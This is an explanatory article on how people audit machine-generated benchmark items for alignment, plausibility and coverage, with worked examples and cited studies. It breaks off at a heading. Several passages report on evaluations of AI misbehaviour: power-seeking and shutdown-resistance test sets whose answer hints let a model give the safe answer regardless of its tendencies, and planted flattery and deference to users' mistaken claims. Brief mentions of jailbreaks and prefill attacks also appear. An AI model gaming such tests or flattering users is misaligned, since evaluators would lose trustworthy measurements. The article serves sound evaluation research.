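# Human audit of machine-generated benchmark items: coverage, alignment, plausibility and the limits of small samples

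## What is a human audit of machine-generated test items, and why do one?

In a human audit of machine-generated test items, people use stated criteria to judge a sample of the questions or tasks that a language model has written for a benchmark, to learn how good the whole set is. A benchmark is a collection of tests that researchers, developers and buyers use to compare AI systems. Specialists once wrote most benchmarks by hand. Language models now write many of them, often thousands of items at a time, and people usually read only a small part of the output before release.

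An item is a single question, task or scenario in a benchmark, together with its answer key, label or scoring rubric. The generator is the language model that writes the items, together with its prompts. It works from a specification, which is a written description of what an item should test and what form it must take. Auditors apply three criteria. Alignment is how well an item, including its key, matches the specification. (This is unrelated to the alignment of AI systems with human values.) Plausibility is how far an item describes something that could happen and reads as if it had. Coverage is how fully the set of items represents the subject it claims to test.

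### From specification to release

Suppose a rail company wants to know whether AI assistants can apply its refund rules. Its staff write a specification that requires each item to state a rule, describe a traveller's case and offer four options, exactly one of them correct. They also write a blueprint, which lists the categories and the intended share of items in each: 40% delays, 30% cancellations, 20% missed connections and 10% lost tickets. They give both to the generator, along with a few examples, and it produces 5,000 items.

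One test item concerns a traveller who bought a return ticket for €48 and whose outward train arrived 65 minutes late. The operator refunds half the fare for delays of an hour or more, and the question is how much the traveller gets back. The options are €0, €12, €24 and €48, and the answer marked correct is €24.

The item now goes through the filters, the automatic checks that remove items before release. A format check confirms that it has four options and one key. A similarity check finds no near-copy in the set. An LLM judge, a language model prompted to rate items or answers, rates it clear. Several other models all answer €24. The item is one of 4,000 that pass the filters.

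The company draws 100 of the 4,000 items at random for audit, and this item is among them. A reviewer who once worked at a ticket counter notices that "half the fare" could mean half the price of the return ticket or half the price of the delayed leg. The second reading gives €12, which is also one of the options. The specification allows only one defensible answer, so the item fails on alignment. The filters passed it because every model involved interpreted the phrase the same way. The item does well on plausibility, since trains run late and people buy return tickets.

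If six of the 100 items fail, the company's best estimate is that about 240 of the 4,000 are faulty. Deleting only those six would leave about 234 faulty items in the set. It is more useful to correct the specification or the prompt, generate the affected items again and draw a fresh sample. The company then releases the set along with the failure rate it found.

*BenchBench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) used much the same process on a larger scale to compare language models as writers of benchmarks. Its specification was a "domain card", a structured summary of topics, typical terms and language requirements extracted from existing benchmarks in computer science, mathematics, medicine and reasoning about other people's beliefs. Six models wrote most of the items, under quotas for topic, format and difficulty. After each batch, the researchers computed the shortfalls and requested more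 items to fill them. They then cut the resulting 16,669 items to 14,893 using format checks, the answers of a panel of ten or more models, and an LLM judge that looked for ambiguity and wrong answer keys.

Two people then audited 150 items, less than 1% of the total. Both fully labelled 146 of them, and at least one rater found a fatal flaw in five of those (3.4%). Zheng and colleagues had spread the sample across items of differing quality, so this figure is not simply the residual failure rate, the share of faulty items among those that passed the filters.

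### One item at a time, or the whole set

A reviewer can judge alignment and plausibility from a single item, but to judge coverage someone has to sort the items, count them and compare the result with the subject. Suppose that in every delay item of the rail benchmark the train is just late enough to earn a refund. Each item might be faultless, yet an assistant that grants a refund to everyone who asks would score well on all of them. A reviewer reading one item at a time could correctly pass every one and still not notice that none of them calls for refusing a refund.

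A generator that writes valid questions may not write varied ones. Shashidhar, Fourier and colleagues (2025), in *YourBench*, a tool that turns documents into test questions, measured both qualities for 26 generators. Human annotators judged 96% of the questions from OpenAI's o3 mini valid, the highest share, but those questions had the lowest score for variety of meaning, 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1. Questions from Qwen2.5 32B had the highest variety, 0.93, and 81% of them were valid. Some generators did well on both measures. Variety is also only a rough stand-in for coverage, because varied questions can still leave out an important topic. Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory*, also separate quality from variety in their ten criteria for generators, treating correctness and fit to the stated demands as properties of each item and diversity as a property of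 the whole set.

### Three jobs under one name

Benchmark papers use "human validation" for three activities that answer different questions.

People may review every item to remove the bad ones. *SkillGenBench* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents can turn documents and code into reusable instructions. Its automatic checks sent a machine-generated task back for rewriting if a strong model could solve it too often without the source material. People then reviewed the tasks that passed the automatic checks, and the finished benchmark contains 187 tasks. For *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), a benchmark of how models behave under pressure, people reviewed every machine-generated scenario for realism, difficulty and match to the behaviour under test before including it. Full review improves the set directly, but the number of rejected items is a measure of the generator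 and is little evidence of what faults the reviewers missed.

In an audit in the strict sense, people review a sample of the items to estimate the quality of the whole set, and most items go unread. For *Automated Benchmark Generation from Domain Guidelines Informed by Bloom's Taxonomy* (2026), three experts reviewed 50 random scenarios from about 5,000 in each subject area, or 1%. Yuan and colleagues checked 80 random items and found six faulty (7.5%), three with wrong keys and three with no correct option. Shashidhar and colleagues audited 2,000 questions, with three ratings for each, and found about 85% valid after filtering.

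The remaining job is to check how answers are scored. When a model replies in free text, an LLM judge often marks the replies, and people mark some of the same ones to see whether the judge can be trusted. For *Bloom*, a tool that writes test scenarios for a chosen behaviour and scores the resulting conversations, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) labelled 40 transcripts by hand and compared eleven judge models with those labels. Scores from Claude Opus 4.1 came closest, with a rank correlation of 0.86. This is evidence only about the marking, since the correlation could be just as high if many of the scenarios were absurd or tested the wrong behaviour.

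Using one expert review both to remove bad questions and to estimate how many remain causes confusion. In *LG-Bench* (2026), a life-science benchmark, the generator wrote 13,250 questions and automatic filtering left 10,597. Experts reviewed 4,153 of these, a mixture of questions that the filters had flagged and a random sample of the others, and removed 397. Of the 10,200 questions released, experts had reviewed 3,756, and the other 6,444 had passed only the automatic filters. The experts' rejection rate, 397 out of 4,153 or 9.6%, is not a reliable estimate of the share of bad questions among those 6,444, because flagged questions were over-represented in the review. The rejection rate in the random sample alone would give such an estimate.

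A single project can keep the jobs separate. For *FinTradeBench*, a set of 1,400 questions on company accounts and share prices, Agrawal, Dutta and colleagues (2026) had a financial expert review every item in a core set of 400, and screened the rest only for catastrophic failures. They tested their LLM judge separately, on human reviews not used to tune it. The protocol of *FinCutBench* (2026), another financial benchmark, also separates whether the final questions are usable from how well the automatic checks work. Its experts see the questions in random order, without the filters' comments.

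### Why machine-written items need their own treatment

Human-written benchmarks also contain faulty items. Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) reported mislabelled and unanswerable questions in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark that predates model-written tests. Three things change when a model writes the items.

The most obvious reason to audit only a sample is the volume of items. Yuan and colleagues report that their generator costs about half a cent and takes less than half a minute per item. Shashidhar and colleagues recreated seven subject areas of MMLU for under $15 and released more than 150,000 question-answer pairs. By contrast, a human-written benchmark of social bias that Anthropic describes took eight people about two person-years. At half a cent each, 10,000 items cost $50 to generate. If a reviewer needs five minutes per item, reading them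 all once takes more than 800 hours, so review has become the expensive step.

Machine-written items also read fluently when they are wrong. A careless human author tends to leave traces that prompt a reviewer to look harder, such as a clumsy sentence or an option that does not fit the grammar of the question. A generator can attach a wrong key to a polished question. The error may then make the question seem difficult, because models that answer correctly are marked wrong. Yuan and colleagues saw signs of this when they added two error-correcting steps to their generator for mathematics questions. The tested models' error rate on the hardest fifth of the items fell from 63% to 52%, which they explain by saying that wrong keys had made the questions look harder than they were.

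Finally, a single flawed prompt can introduce the same fault into every item it generates, whereas different human authors tend to make different mistakes. A practitioner interviewed for *Examining the Expanding Role of Synthetic Data Throughout the AI Development Pipeline* (Kapania, Ballard and colleagues, 2025) wanted safety-testing prompts about a range of social and cultural identities, but found that "all the responses were about tacos". One example in the generator's instructions mentioned Mexican food and had overridden the rest. An auditor can spot a fault this widespread within a few items, and one correction at the source removes it everywhere. A fault confined to one small category is harder to catch, because a random sample may contain few or no items from that category.

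One could object that a modest share of bad items does little harm if the purpose is to rank models. Yuan and colleagues offer an argument of this kind. Let K be the share of faulty items, and suppose that two models are equally accurate on them. The faulty items then cancel out of the comparison, and

observed gap = (1 − K) × true gap.

The better model stays ahead, but with K at 7.5%, a true gap of 10 points appears as 9.25. Yuan and colleagues conclude that such noise does not affect the statistical significance of a ranking. That understates the effect, because a smaller gap takes more items to detect, roughly 17% more in this example. The assumption of equal accuracy matters more. On the refund question, a model gains a point if it reads "the fare" as the generator did and loses one if it takes the other reading. Models from the same developer may well share such tendencies. Zheng and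 colleagues found effects of this kind that were usually modest but uneven. On one computer-science set, GPT models scored 2.6 points higher on items from their own family than on other items, and Claude models scored 9.1 points lower. Differences in item difficulty could also produce such gaps. The equation can't show whether the faults in a particular set are neutral, so someone has to look at the items.

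### From crowdworker ratings to spot checks

*Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al., 2022) brought the method to wide attention. Perez and colleagues had language models write 154 evaluation sets, many of them on traits such as political views or a stated wish for power. For part of the collection, they first prompted a model for the question, then used a separate request to determine which answer displayed the trait. Crowdworkers rated examples from the sets as highly relevant and agreed with 90 to 100% of the labels, in some cases more often than for comparable sets written by people. Machine-written tests therefore looked both easy to produce and sound, although later re-examination found wrong answer keys and missing answer options in some of the sets. In October 2023, Anthropic wrote that its models could produce evaluations in minutes rather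 than the days or months people needed, but that it still relied on people to verify their accuracy.

Kapania and colleagues studied how practitioners do this verification in their ordinary work. Between May and August 2024 they interviewed 19 practitioners who build generative AI and 10 specialists in responsible AI, from 14 organisations in the United States. The interviews covered all kinds of model-generated data, for training as well as testing. The most common way to validate the data was to look at some of it, which participants called "spot-checking" or "eyeballing". One practitioner would scroll through a new dataset and ask whether it made sense and followed the instructions. Another inspected examples every few weeks. Participants described the work as subjective and dependent on intuition, and acknowledged that it was less consistent when different team members did it. A few ran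 small studies with doctors or other experts. One team accepted items when the generating model's own confidence exceeded 90%, a procedure the practitioner recognised as circular.

Participants also called validation a consistent bottleneck. Generated data was attractive for its scale and variety, but these also made it slow to check by hand. Many participants could not say what "good" data would look like when they had no real data for comparison. Some measured diversity by counting duplicates, which does not test coverage. Deadlines also discouraged checking. "Honestly, people just don't want to do [the validation] right now," said one practitioner, because everything else was urgent. The 29 interviews, with participants recruited partly through the researchers' own networks, cannot show how common each habit is across the industry. They do show how an audit differs from a spot check. Auditors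 write down their criteria before they start, draw the items by a known method, have more than one person judge them independently, and report how many failed.

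## How do reviewers judge whether an item tests what it is meant to test?

"Does this item match its specification?" is too broad a question to put to a reviewer. Two careful people can answer it differently because one is thinking about the topic and the other about the answer key. It is easier to see what a reviewer objects to if auditors break alignment into smaller questions, each with a yes or no answer:

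1. Does the item call for the knowledge, skill or behaviour that the specification names?
2. Is the answer key or label correct?
3. Is there exactly one defensible answer?
4. Does the category tag fit?
5. Does the scoring rubric reward the right thing?
6. Does a model need the intended skill to solve the item, with no shortcut around it?

Some review questions apply only to certain items. A multiple-choice item usually has no rubric. An item about a model's preferences has a label marking which option shows the behaviour under test, rather than a right answer.

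### One item, six questions

Suppose the rail company adds items that require a written reply, which an LLM judge marks against a rubric. In one item, the rule is that when the operator cancels a train, passengers who take a later one get half their fare back and those who do not travel get all of it. Ana paid €80. The operator cancelled her 14:00 train, so she took the 16:00 and arrived two hours late. How much does she get back? The key is €80 and the category tag is "delays". The rubric gives one point each for the correct amount, an apology and a friendly tone.

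The item appears to test the right skill, since it states a rule, describes a case and asks the assistant to apply the rule to the case. But the answer key is wrong, because Ana did travel and so gets €40. The question has only one defensible answer, so correcting the key fixes the item. The earlier refund item needed a new question because "half the fare" had two reasonable readings.

The item is also wrongly tagged as a delay item, because the rule that decides the case is about cancellations. The wrong tag does not change a model's total score, but the company would count the item towards its quota of delay items and report the result under the wrong heading. The rubric is a more serious problem, because even with the key corrected, a reply that gives the wrong amount but apologises warmly earns two points out of three.

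The shortcut is the easiest fault to miss. Half the fare is a common refund for a two-hour delay, so a model could answer €40 from memory without using the rule. A reviewer can check for this by covering the rule and trying to answer the question. Changing the refund in the rule from a half to a third would make the remembered answer wrong.

Ana's item fails four of the six questions. It counts once in the failure rate, because a single "no" is enough to fail an item, but the company can use the separate answers to see what to repair. If all the rubrics came from one prompt, for example, the point for an apology is probably in every one of them. Reviewers should also reach their own answer before they look at the key, since a confident explanation of a wrong answer can be persuasive.

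### Faults in a widely used set of safety tests

Published benchmarks contain most of these faults. In 2024, researchers re-examined about 24,500 multiple-choice questions from a collection that Perez and colleagues had released in 2022. The questions covered 16 categories, such as whether a model wants power or would resist being shut down. People wrote roughly a third of them, and language models wrote the rest.

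The labels were reversed throughout the model-written questions on power and on wealth, so a model that turned power down was scored as power-seeking. Some answer options came with hints. One pair had notes explaining which option showed a desire for influence, and another included an instruction to pick a particular option. A model can use such hints to give the safe answer regardless of its own tendencies. Other records had answer options but no question, or several questions run together, and some questions appeared ten times or more.

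The human-written questions also had problems, including convoluted wording and considerations irrelevant to the behaviour under test. The researchers had an LLM judge grade all the questions out of ten for relevance, correct labels and freedom from such distractions. The model-written questions averaged 8.1 and the human-written ones 7.2. An LLM judge can make mistakes, but the result is a reason not to treat human-written items as the standard that machine-written ones have to match.

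These faults also differ in how easy they are to find. A reviewer who reads five questions from a category with reversed labels will notice the problem. The hints were rare, so a reviewer could read a hundred questions without seeing one.

### Turning expert judgements into a number

Test developers in education, employment and health research faced this problem long before language models existed. They ask panels of experts to judge a test's content validity, which is how well its content represents its subject.

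C. H. Lawshe, an industrial psychologist, published one of the first numerical methods in 1975, when civil rights laws and court cases were pressing American employers to show that their hiring tests were related to the job. Wilson, Pan and Schumsky (2012), in *Recalculation of the Critical Values for Lawshe's Content Validity Ratio*, describe how it works. Each expert rates an item as "essential", "useful, but not essential" or "not necessary". The content validity ratio (CVR) is then

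CVR = (nₑ − N/2) / (N/2),

where nₑ is the number of experts who call the item essential and N is the size of the panel. If nine out of ten experts call an item essential, its ratio is (9 − 5) / 5 = 0.8. An even split gives 0, full agreement gives 1, and an item that most of the panel considers inessential gets a negative score.

Lawshe also printed a table, calculated by a colleague, Lowell Schipper, of the lowest ratio that would be unlikely to arise by chance. Smaller panels generally need higher ratios. With 40 experts 0.29 is enough, while nine experts need 0.78. But the figure dips to 0.75 for eight experts before rising to 0.99 for seven. Wilson and colleagues suspected an error and set out to recompute the table. The dip would be expected if each expert tossed a coin, because votes come in whole numbers. The smallest majorities that coin tosses would produce less than 5% of the time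 are seven votes out of eight and eight out of nine, which give ratios of 0.75 and 0.78.

Agreement better than chance is a low standard for a benchmark item. If one expert in eight thinks an item does not belong, someone should find out why. Reviewers using this method also judge only whether an item belongs in the test. A panel could unanimously call Ana's question essential, because the company wants to test refunds after cancellations, even though the answer key is wrong.

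Health researchers often use a simpler measure, the content validity index. For a single item, the index (I-CVI) is the share of experts who judge it relevant:

I-CVI = number of experts who judge the item relevant / number of experts.

If nine out of ten reviewers rate an item relevant, its item-level content validity index (I-CVI) is 0.9. If the panel treats "relevant" and "essential" as equivalent, the I-CVI is Lawshe's content validity ratio (CVR) on a different scale, since CVR = 2 × I-CVI − 1.

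Combining the item scores into one figure for the whole test is harder. *The content validity index* (2006), a critique of how nurse researchers used the measure, found that they were using two methods under the same name. The stricter method, universal agreement (S-CVI/UA), gives the share of items that every expert approved. The more lenient one (S-CVI/Ave) averages the item-level scores. Two invented sets of ten items, each judged by ten reviewers, show how much the two results can differ.

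| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Votes | Nine of the ten reviewers approve each item | All ten reviewers approve nine items, and none approves the tenth |
| Average (S-CVI/Ave) | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Universal agreement (S-CVI/UA) | 0 | 0.90 |
| Items that most reviewers reject | 0 | 1 |

Set A may have no bad items, just one reviewer who is stricter than the others. Set B has an item that every reviewer rejects, yet its average is the same, so the average can't be read as a pass rate. A follow-up, *Is the CVI an acceptable indicator of content validity?* (2007), defends the index as easy to calculate and understand, but acknowledges that the index doesn't adjust for chance agreement. It proposes converting the item-level scores into a form of kappa, an agreement coefficient that does adjust for chance.

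### A score of 0.932

Jia, Lan and colleagues (2026) used the averaged index on machine-written items in *CASTLE*, a benchmark that tests whether language models respond safely to students with different needs. Each of its 92,908 items is in Chinese or English, belongs to one of 15 risk categories, and combines a student's question with a profile that includes the student's age, personality, mood and recent results. Four language models took turns writing the items.

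For the audit, the researchers drew 2,000 items at random in each language, and ten experts reviewed every item. The experts judged each item valid or invalid on four points: whether the question was natural and plausible in a real educational setting, whether it was coherent in context, whether the profile was realistic, and whether the question was consistent with the profile. They gave 160,000 verdicts in total. The average index was 0.932.

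If the index gives the four points equal weight, about 7% of the verdicts were "invalid". The experts agreed closely (Fleiss' kappa, an agreement coefficient, was 0.890), so most of their rejections must have coincided, as in Set B. Jia and colleagues give only one figure for the four points together, so the share of faulty items could be anywhere from about 7%, if the same items failed on all four points, to about 27%, if each faulty item failed on only one.

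A larger limitation is that reviewers are not asked whether the item tests the risk in its category tag. Only the last of the four questions is about alignment, and it compares two parts of the item with each other. In one published example, a 15-year-old who has recently failed at something and feels ashamed asks, "What's the best approach for studying when I don't feel motivated?" The question is natural and coherent, and it suits the profile. But its category is "knowledge limitations", and it is hard to see how the answer would show whether a model handles the limits of its knowledge safely. The item could pass all four checks without testing the risk in its tag.

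Another example has the opposite problem. A student asks how to get someone else to do his homework without being caught, which clearly belongs under academic misconduct. But the instructions to the generator required questions that look ordinary and do not directly express a bad intention, so that only the profile would reveal the danger. A model can recognise this question as a request for help with cheating without knowing anything about the student, so the item does not test the personalised judgement that the benchmark is about.

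The audit is large and careful, with far more reviewers per item than most. It supports the claim that the questions and profiles are believable and fit together. It could support the claim that the items measure 15 kinds of risk only if the experts had also answered a fifth question, about the risk category.

### How strict should a pass be?

Even with the right questions, the result depends on how close a match has to be. *Agent-R²* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much difference this can make. It describes a system that generates office tasks for training AI agents, not for a benchmark, but each task has the same parts as a benchmark item: an instruction, attached files and a rubric, which has about 15 entries on average. The system first extracts a workflow, a series of steps that someone in a given occupation might carry out, and then writes a task to match it.

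The researchers audited 100 of the roughly 4,000 tasks by hand. Of these, 86 fully matched their workflows. The other 14 were on topic but departed from the workflow. Some asked for descriptive calculations where the workflow called for a causal analysis or a simulation, some left out an important cross-check, and others omitted or changed one of the documents to be produced. The pass rate is therefore 100% if an item only has to be on topic and 86% if it has to match fully.

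Pan and colleagues used the stricter standard for their headline figure, and it is usually the right one for a benchmark. A test of causal analysis should not include a task that needs only averages and totals, even if the subject matter is closely related. A looser standard makes sense for a broader aim, such as surveying how models handle office work in general. Auditors should choose the standard before they see the items, because borderline cases are easier to excuse when they are holding up a benchmark's release.

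The rubrics did much better, with 99.8% of their entries valid and only two wrong values. Part of the difference from 86% comes from counting entries instead of tasks, since two wrong entries are a tiny share of the total but could affect two tasks in a hundred. The more important reason is that reviewers can only check entries that exist. If a workflow calls for a cross-check and the generator leaves it out of both the instruction and the rubric, every rubric entry may still be correct, and an agent that never makes the cross-check will get full marks. To find such an omission, a reviewer has to start from the specification and look for missing entries.

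A separate check of the same 100 tasks found that 85 could be completed using the instruction and the attached files. A task must pass both checks to be usable, so this figure can't replace the 86% or be averaged with it. The number of tasks that passed both is between 71, if no task failed both checks, and 85, if every poorly matched task was also unworkable. Publishing the verdicts for each task would show the exact number.

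### Evidence from how models answer

Reviewers cannot detect some faults by reading items one by one, but researchers can look for them in the pattern of models' answers.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use a standard measure from educational testing called item discrimination. For each question, they calculate the correlation across many models between the score on that question and the score on all the others. Models that do well on the other questions should usually do better on a sound one. A correlation near or below zero is a warning sign, and one possible cause is a wrong answer key, which penalises models that know the answer. Among 567 questions from the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, the best models did worse than weaker ones on some. MMLU-Pro, a revised version with expert-reviewed items, had far fewer such questions but still had some.

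The researchers found a subtler problem in a set of 1,000 deduction questions from bAbI, an older collection of simple reasoning tests. A typical item says that wolves are afraid of mice and that Emily is a wolf, and asks what Emily is afraid of. A reviewer could approve this question on every point in the checklist, because it calls for deduction, the key is correct and there is only one answer. But when the researchers grouped questions on which models' scores rose and fell together, the groups followed the animal in the answer. Some models seem to have favored certain animals as answers, perhaps because people usually think of wolves as frightening, and this tendency explained part of their scores. Reviewers can detect this shortcut only by comparing many models' results on many questions.

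Low discrimination is a reason to reread an item, but it doesn't prove the item is faulty. A question that every model answers correctly has no discrimination, and a good question about a rare skill may have low discrimination because it has little in common with the rest of the test. The method can also miss a fault shared by the whole set, because it only compares items with each other. If every rubric gives credit for an apology, models that apologize will do well on all the items, and the items will appear consistent.

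Comparing two sets of questions meant to measure the same thing can expose this kind of fault. In the re-examined safety questions, Claude 3 Haiku gave the answer labelled power-seeking to 25% of the human-written questions and 88% of the model-written ones. Reversed labels alone could produce this gap, since a model that chose the power-seeking option 12% of the time would then score 88%. But they cannot explain all of the differences, because the two sources gave significantly different results in 14 of the 16 categories. When the researchers generated new questions with a more recent model and steered it towards the topics in the human-written set, the gap shrank to two or three percentage points. The original two sets had covered different situations under the same name. The comparison does not show which set better tested the intended behaviour.

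### Testing with a planted behaviour

Researchers can run a stronger test if they know in advance what result a benchmark should give. Gupta and colleagues ran such a test on Bloom, their scenario-writing tool. They picked ten unusual behaviours, including flattery, deferring to users' mistaken claims and defending the moral worth of inanimate objects. For each behaviour, they instructed one copy of a Claude model to show it and left another copy unchanged. Bloom ran 50 conversations with each copy and repeated the experiment three times. The models that conducted and judged the conversations had no access to the instruction.

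If the scenarios give the behaviour a chance to appear, the instructed copy should score higher, and for nine of the ten behaviours it did. In the results Anthropic published with the tool, the instructed copy clearly defended objects in about 70% of conversations and the ordinary copy in almost none. The exception was self-promotion. When the researchers read those conversations, they found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as often as the instructed one. The test had no difference to detect, so its failure to separate the two models did not count against the scenarios.

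The nine successes are good evidence that Bloom's scenarios as a whole respond to the behaviours they are named after. A set of questions with reversed labels would have failed this test. The evidence has two limits. First, a model instructed to flatter people may do so at every opportunity, which makes it easier to catch than a model with a slight natural tendency. Second, the comparison uses totals over 50 conversations, so the difference could still have appeared even if a fair number of them were irrelevant.

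The third and more serious point is that the researchers used the same written description of the behaviour to instruct the model and to generate the scenarios. If a description of flattery in fact described ordinary politeness, the instructed copy of the model would become more polite, the scenarios would detect the politeness, and the test would succeed. A successful test therefore shows that the scenarios match the description, but people must still judge whether the description captures what they mean by flattery.

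The result also depends on the model that conducts the conversations. In a further experiment, Gupta and colleagues changed that model and kept the scenarios fixed. For one behaviour, steadily rising enthusiasm, the gap between the instructed and ordinary copies was about six points on a ten-point scale with most models in that role, but about one point with GPT-5. Someone who had tried only GPT-5 might have blamed the scenarios for the small gap.

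The 40 hand-labelled conversations check only Bloom's judge, so they can't show whether the scenarios are fair tests. To audit the scenarios, reviewers would read the description and the scenario without the conversation, then say what a model with the behaviour would do differently from a model without it. A scenario would fail if the reviewers couldn't identify a difference.

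## How do reviewers judge whether an item is plausible?

An item can pass every alignment check and still describe something that would never happen, or use wording that nobody would use. Results from such an item may not carry over to real use. For example, an assistant that handles tidy, fully explained refund questions may struggle with the messages passengers actually send. Auditors therefore ask reviewers about plausibility separately, usually by asking whether an item is "realistic", which reviewers can interpret in at least four ways.

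### Four meanings of "realistic"

- The situation is possible. An item about a passenger who takes a train from London to New York fails, however well its times and fares add up.
- Its parts are consistent. An item fails if a train due at 14:00 arrives at 14:40, "65 minutes late", although both figures are ordinary.
- It is typical of real use. A passenger who goes into labour on a train, leaves by ambulance and later asks for a refund is possible, but a ticket office may never meet one.
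- The text reads naturally. "Pursuant to the applicable rule, please state the refund owed to me" describes a common situation in words that few passengers would choose.

Inconsistency is often the hardest flaw to see because each detail looks fine by itself. Afrin, Ha and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Automated Evaluation of AI-Generated Item Drafts in Clinical Assessment*, had physicians review 512 exam questions written by GPT-4. In one draft, the patient takes a drug known to cause acute kidney injury, which suggests that diagnosis, but the marked answer is about blood and protein in the urine, which the injury may or may not cause. The patient is also short of breath, but nothing in the history or examination addresses this. A physician noticed these inconsistencies, but GPT-4, used as a judge, described the question as clear and concise.

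Reviewers need different knowledge to judge each meaning of "plausible". Any careful reader can catch the wrong arrival time, but it took a physician to catch the kidney question. Someone who has worked at a ticket counter knows which cases are common, and a passenger can judge whether an item is worded the way a passenger would write it.

A single question about realism mixes these judgements together. In *Generation and annotation of item usage scenarios in e-commerce using large language models*, Hagiri, Okamoto and colleagues (2025) had a model list situations in which people might use household products, and three people checked each of the 2,925 results. Reviewers judged whether each scenario was realistic and whether it used the product properly, but they had only one box to tick if it seemed unlikely. At least two reviewers rejected 89 scenarios, and the researchers then had to sort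 these by hand to find out why.

Only eight of the 89 described a highly improbable situation, such as hosting a hair-removal event at home. Another 35 described misusing the product, and 21 did not describe a use at all. One of these 21, listed under pet food, was regular vet visits for a guinea pig. That is plausible, but it is not what the researchers had asked for, so the fault is one of alignment.

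Not every test needs all four kinds of realism. *ESL-Bench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses health records built for 100 invented people to test whether AI agents can trace a change, such as a lower resting heart rate, to its cause. Hard limits keep the simulated measurements physiologically possible, and explicit rules link events to their effects, so that taking up jogging lowers the resting heart rate. Li and colleagues argue that the test needs realistic causes and statistics rather than clinical fidelity. That is reasonable for a test of reasoning over records, but it would not be enough to support a claim about how well an agent serves real patients, whose records have gaps and errors.

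### Rating items on a scale

The simplest method is to have people rate items. For *Pressure Reveals Character*, the benchmark of behaviour under pressure, 100 participants from a specialist AI pool rated 100 of the 904 scenarios from 1 to 5, with five raters per scenario. The mean rating for overall realism was 4.10.

That figure averages five scales, three of which measure something other than realism: whether the user's intention is clear (4.35), whether it is important for AI to handle the case well (4.23) and whether the scenario tests the behaviour it claims to test (4.17). The two scales closest to realism, naturalness (3.91) and plausibility (3.86), had the lowest means. The researchers defined plausibility as likelihood in real AI use.

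It is hard to say whether 3.86 is good, because the study reports no ratings of real conversations for comparison. The scenarios would be about as believable as real conversations if the same people had given those 3.9, but much less believable if they had given them 4.7. Each participant also rated only five scenarios on average, so they had little experience to help them decide what deserves a 3 or a 4.

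Reviewers also differ in how strictly they judge plausibility. In the study of household products, the most lenient reviewer rejected 2.4% of the scenarios and the strictest rejected 21.5%. Different groups read about different products, which may explain part of the spread. Hagiri and colleagues could have included situations reported by real shoppers to measure how often a strict reviewer rejects things that people really do.

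*ChatGPT versus human in generating medical graduate exam multiple choice questions* (2023) included questions by human examiners as a baseline. Five assessors rated both sets on five qualities, including clarity and relevance. Afrin and colleagues, in their review of such studies, report that the only significant difference was in relevance, where ChatGPT's questions averaged 7.56 and the examiners' 7.88. The examiners' average was only slightly higher, but without it a reader might take 7.56 for a poor score.

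A baseline works only if reviewers don't know which items are real. If they do, their ratings may reflect what they think of AI. The real items should also resemble the generated ones in length and format. Auditors should remove names and other private details from the real items without revealing that they are real.

### Should a rare case lose marks?

*Pressure Reveals Character* attributes its lower plausibility score to deliberately extreme scenarios, such as jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules) and prefill attacks, in which an attacker writes the start of the model's reply and the model continues it. Such cases do not represent typical use, but the researchers consider them essential to the test.

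The explanation is reasonable, since raters had to say how likely each scenario was and most users never attempt a jailbreak. Separate averages for the extreme and ordinary scenarios would test it. If it is right, the ordinary ones should score clearly higher. Rarity explains the naturalness score less well, because a rare request can still sound like something a person would write.

Reviewers have some reason to mark rare items down. Most benchmarks count every item equally, so a set full of emergencies is a poor measure of performance on an ordinary day. A generator told to write difficult cases can also make them difficult by piling up coincidences. But if reviewers reject everything unusual, the benchmark will measure only routine work and leave out the rare cases, where mistakes may do the most harm.

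Reviewers should record how typical an item is, but not fail it for being rare. They can then judge whether, given the situation, events would unfold as described and the person would write that way. The item about the passenger who went into labour passes if she asks a week later whether she can get any money back for the rest of the journey, but fails if she messages the refund desk from the ambulance and quotes the relevant clause. Rarity should count against an item only when the specification asks for typical cases, and then as a fault of alignment. How many rare cases a benchmark should contain is a question of coverage.

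### Telling generated items from real ones

Auditors can also run a discrimination test instead of asking for a rating. They shuffle generated and real items and ask reviewers to say which is which. If half the items are real, guessing gives 50% correct, so a result near 50% means reviewers can barely tell the difference. The test needs real items because without them, a reviewer who called everything "generated" would be right every time.

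This method avoids the problem of what a 4 means, but it gives less information about what is wrong than ratings on separate scales do. Reviewers may recognise generated refund questions because they never contain a spelling mistake, which might not matter, or because every passenger remembers the exact arrival time, which probably does. The score is the same in both cases. The two methods are easy to combine by having reviewers rate each item in a mixed set, then guess its source and say what gave it away.

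In *QUEST-AI*, Bedi, Fleming and colleagues (2024) tested whether reviewers could tell GPT-4's questions from human-written ones in the style of the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4 wrote 50 questions, each modelled on a real sample question. The researchers shuffled these with 50 human-written questions from the exam's published samples, leaving out any with images to keep the format uniform. Three physicians and two medical students answered all 100 questions and guessed whether GPT-4 or a human had written each one. On average they guessed correctly 51.8% of the time (95% confidence interval 46.1% to 57.5%).

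A simple model helps to interpret these figures. Suppose reviewers recognise the source of a share r of the items and guess the rest. Then

accuracy = r + (1 − r)/2 = 1/2 + r/2.

An accuracy of 51.8% corresponds to recognising 3.6% of the items, and the top of the interval, 57.5%, to recognising 15%. Bedi and colleagues conclude that there were no identifiable systematic differences between the two kinds of question. Their result supports only the narrower claim that these five people noticed few differences while also answering the questions.

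### Believable questions with wrong answers

In a separate task, three physicians checked the 50 generated questions for correctness and could consult any reference. At least one of them found a fault in 18 questions, or 36%. Nine had more than one correct answer, six had the wrong answer marked as correct, and three had no correct answer among the options.

A question with any of these faults can still read normally, so reviewers who had only asked whether each item looked like a real exam question would have had little reason to reject these 18. An audit therefore needs to judge plausibility and correctness separately, and a good result on one cannot make up for a missing result on the other.

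The physicians did not check the human-written questions for faults, so the 36% cannot be compared with a rate for human authors. The figure includes every question that even one of the three objected to, and it comes from a 2023 model, so it does not show how often current generators make mistakes.

Bedi and colleagues found further evidence in the generated questions' favour, as assessors who did well on the human-written questions also did well on the generated ones, with a correlation of 0.95. But there were only five assessors, and if the physicians outscored the students on both sets, that alone could produce a high correlation.

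### Starting from something real

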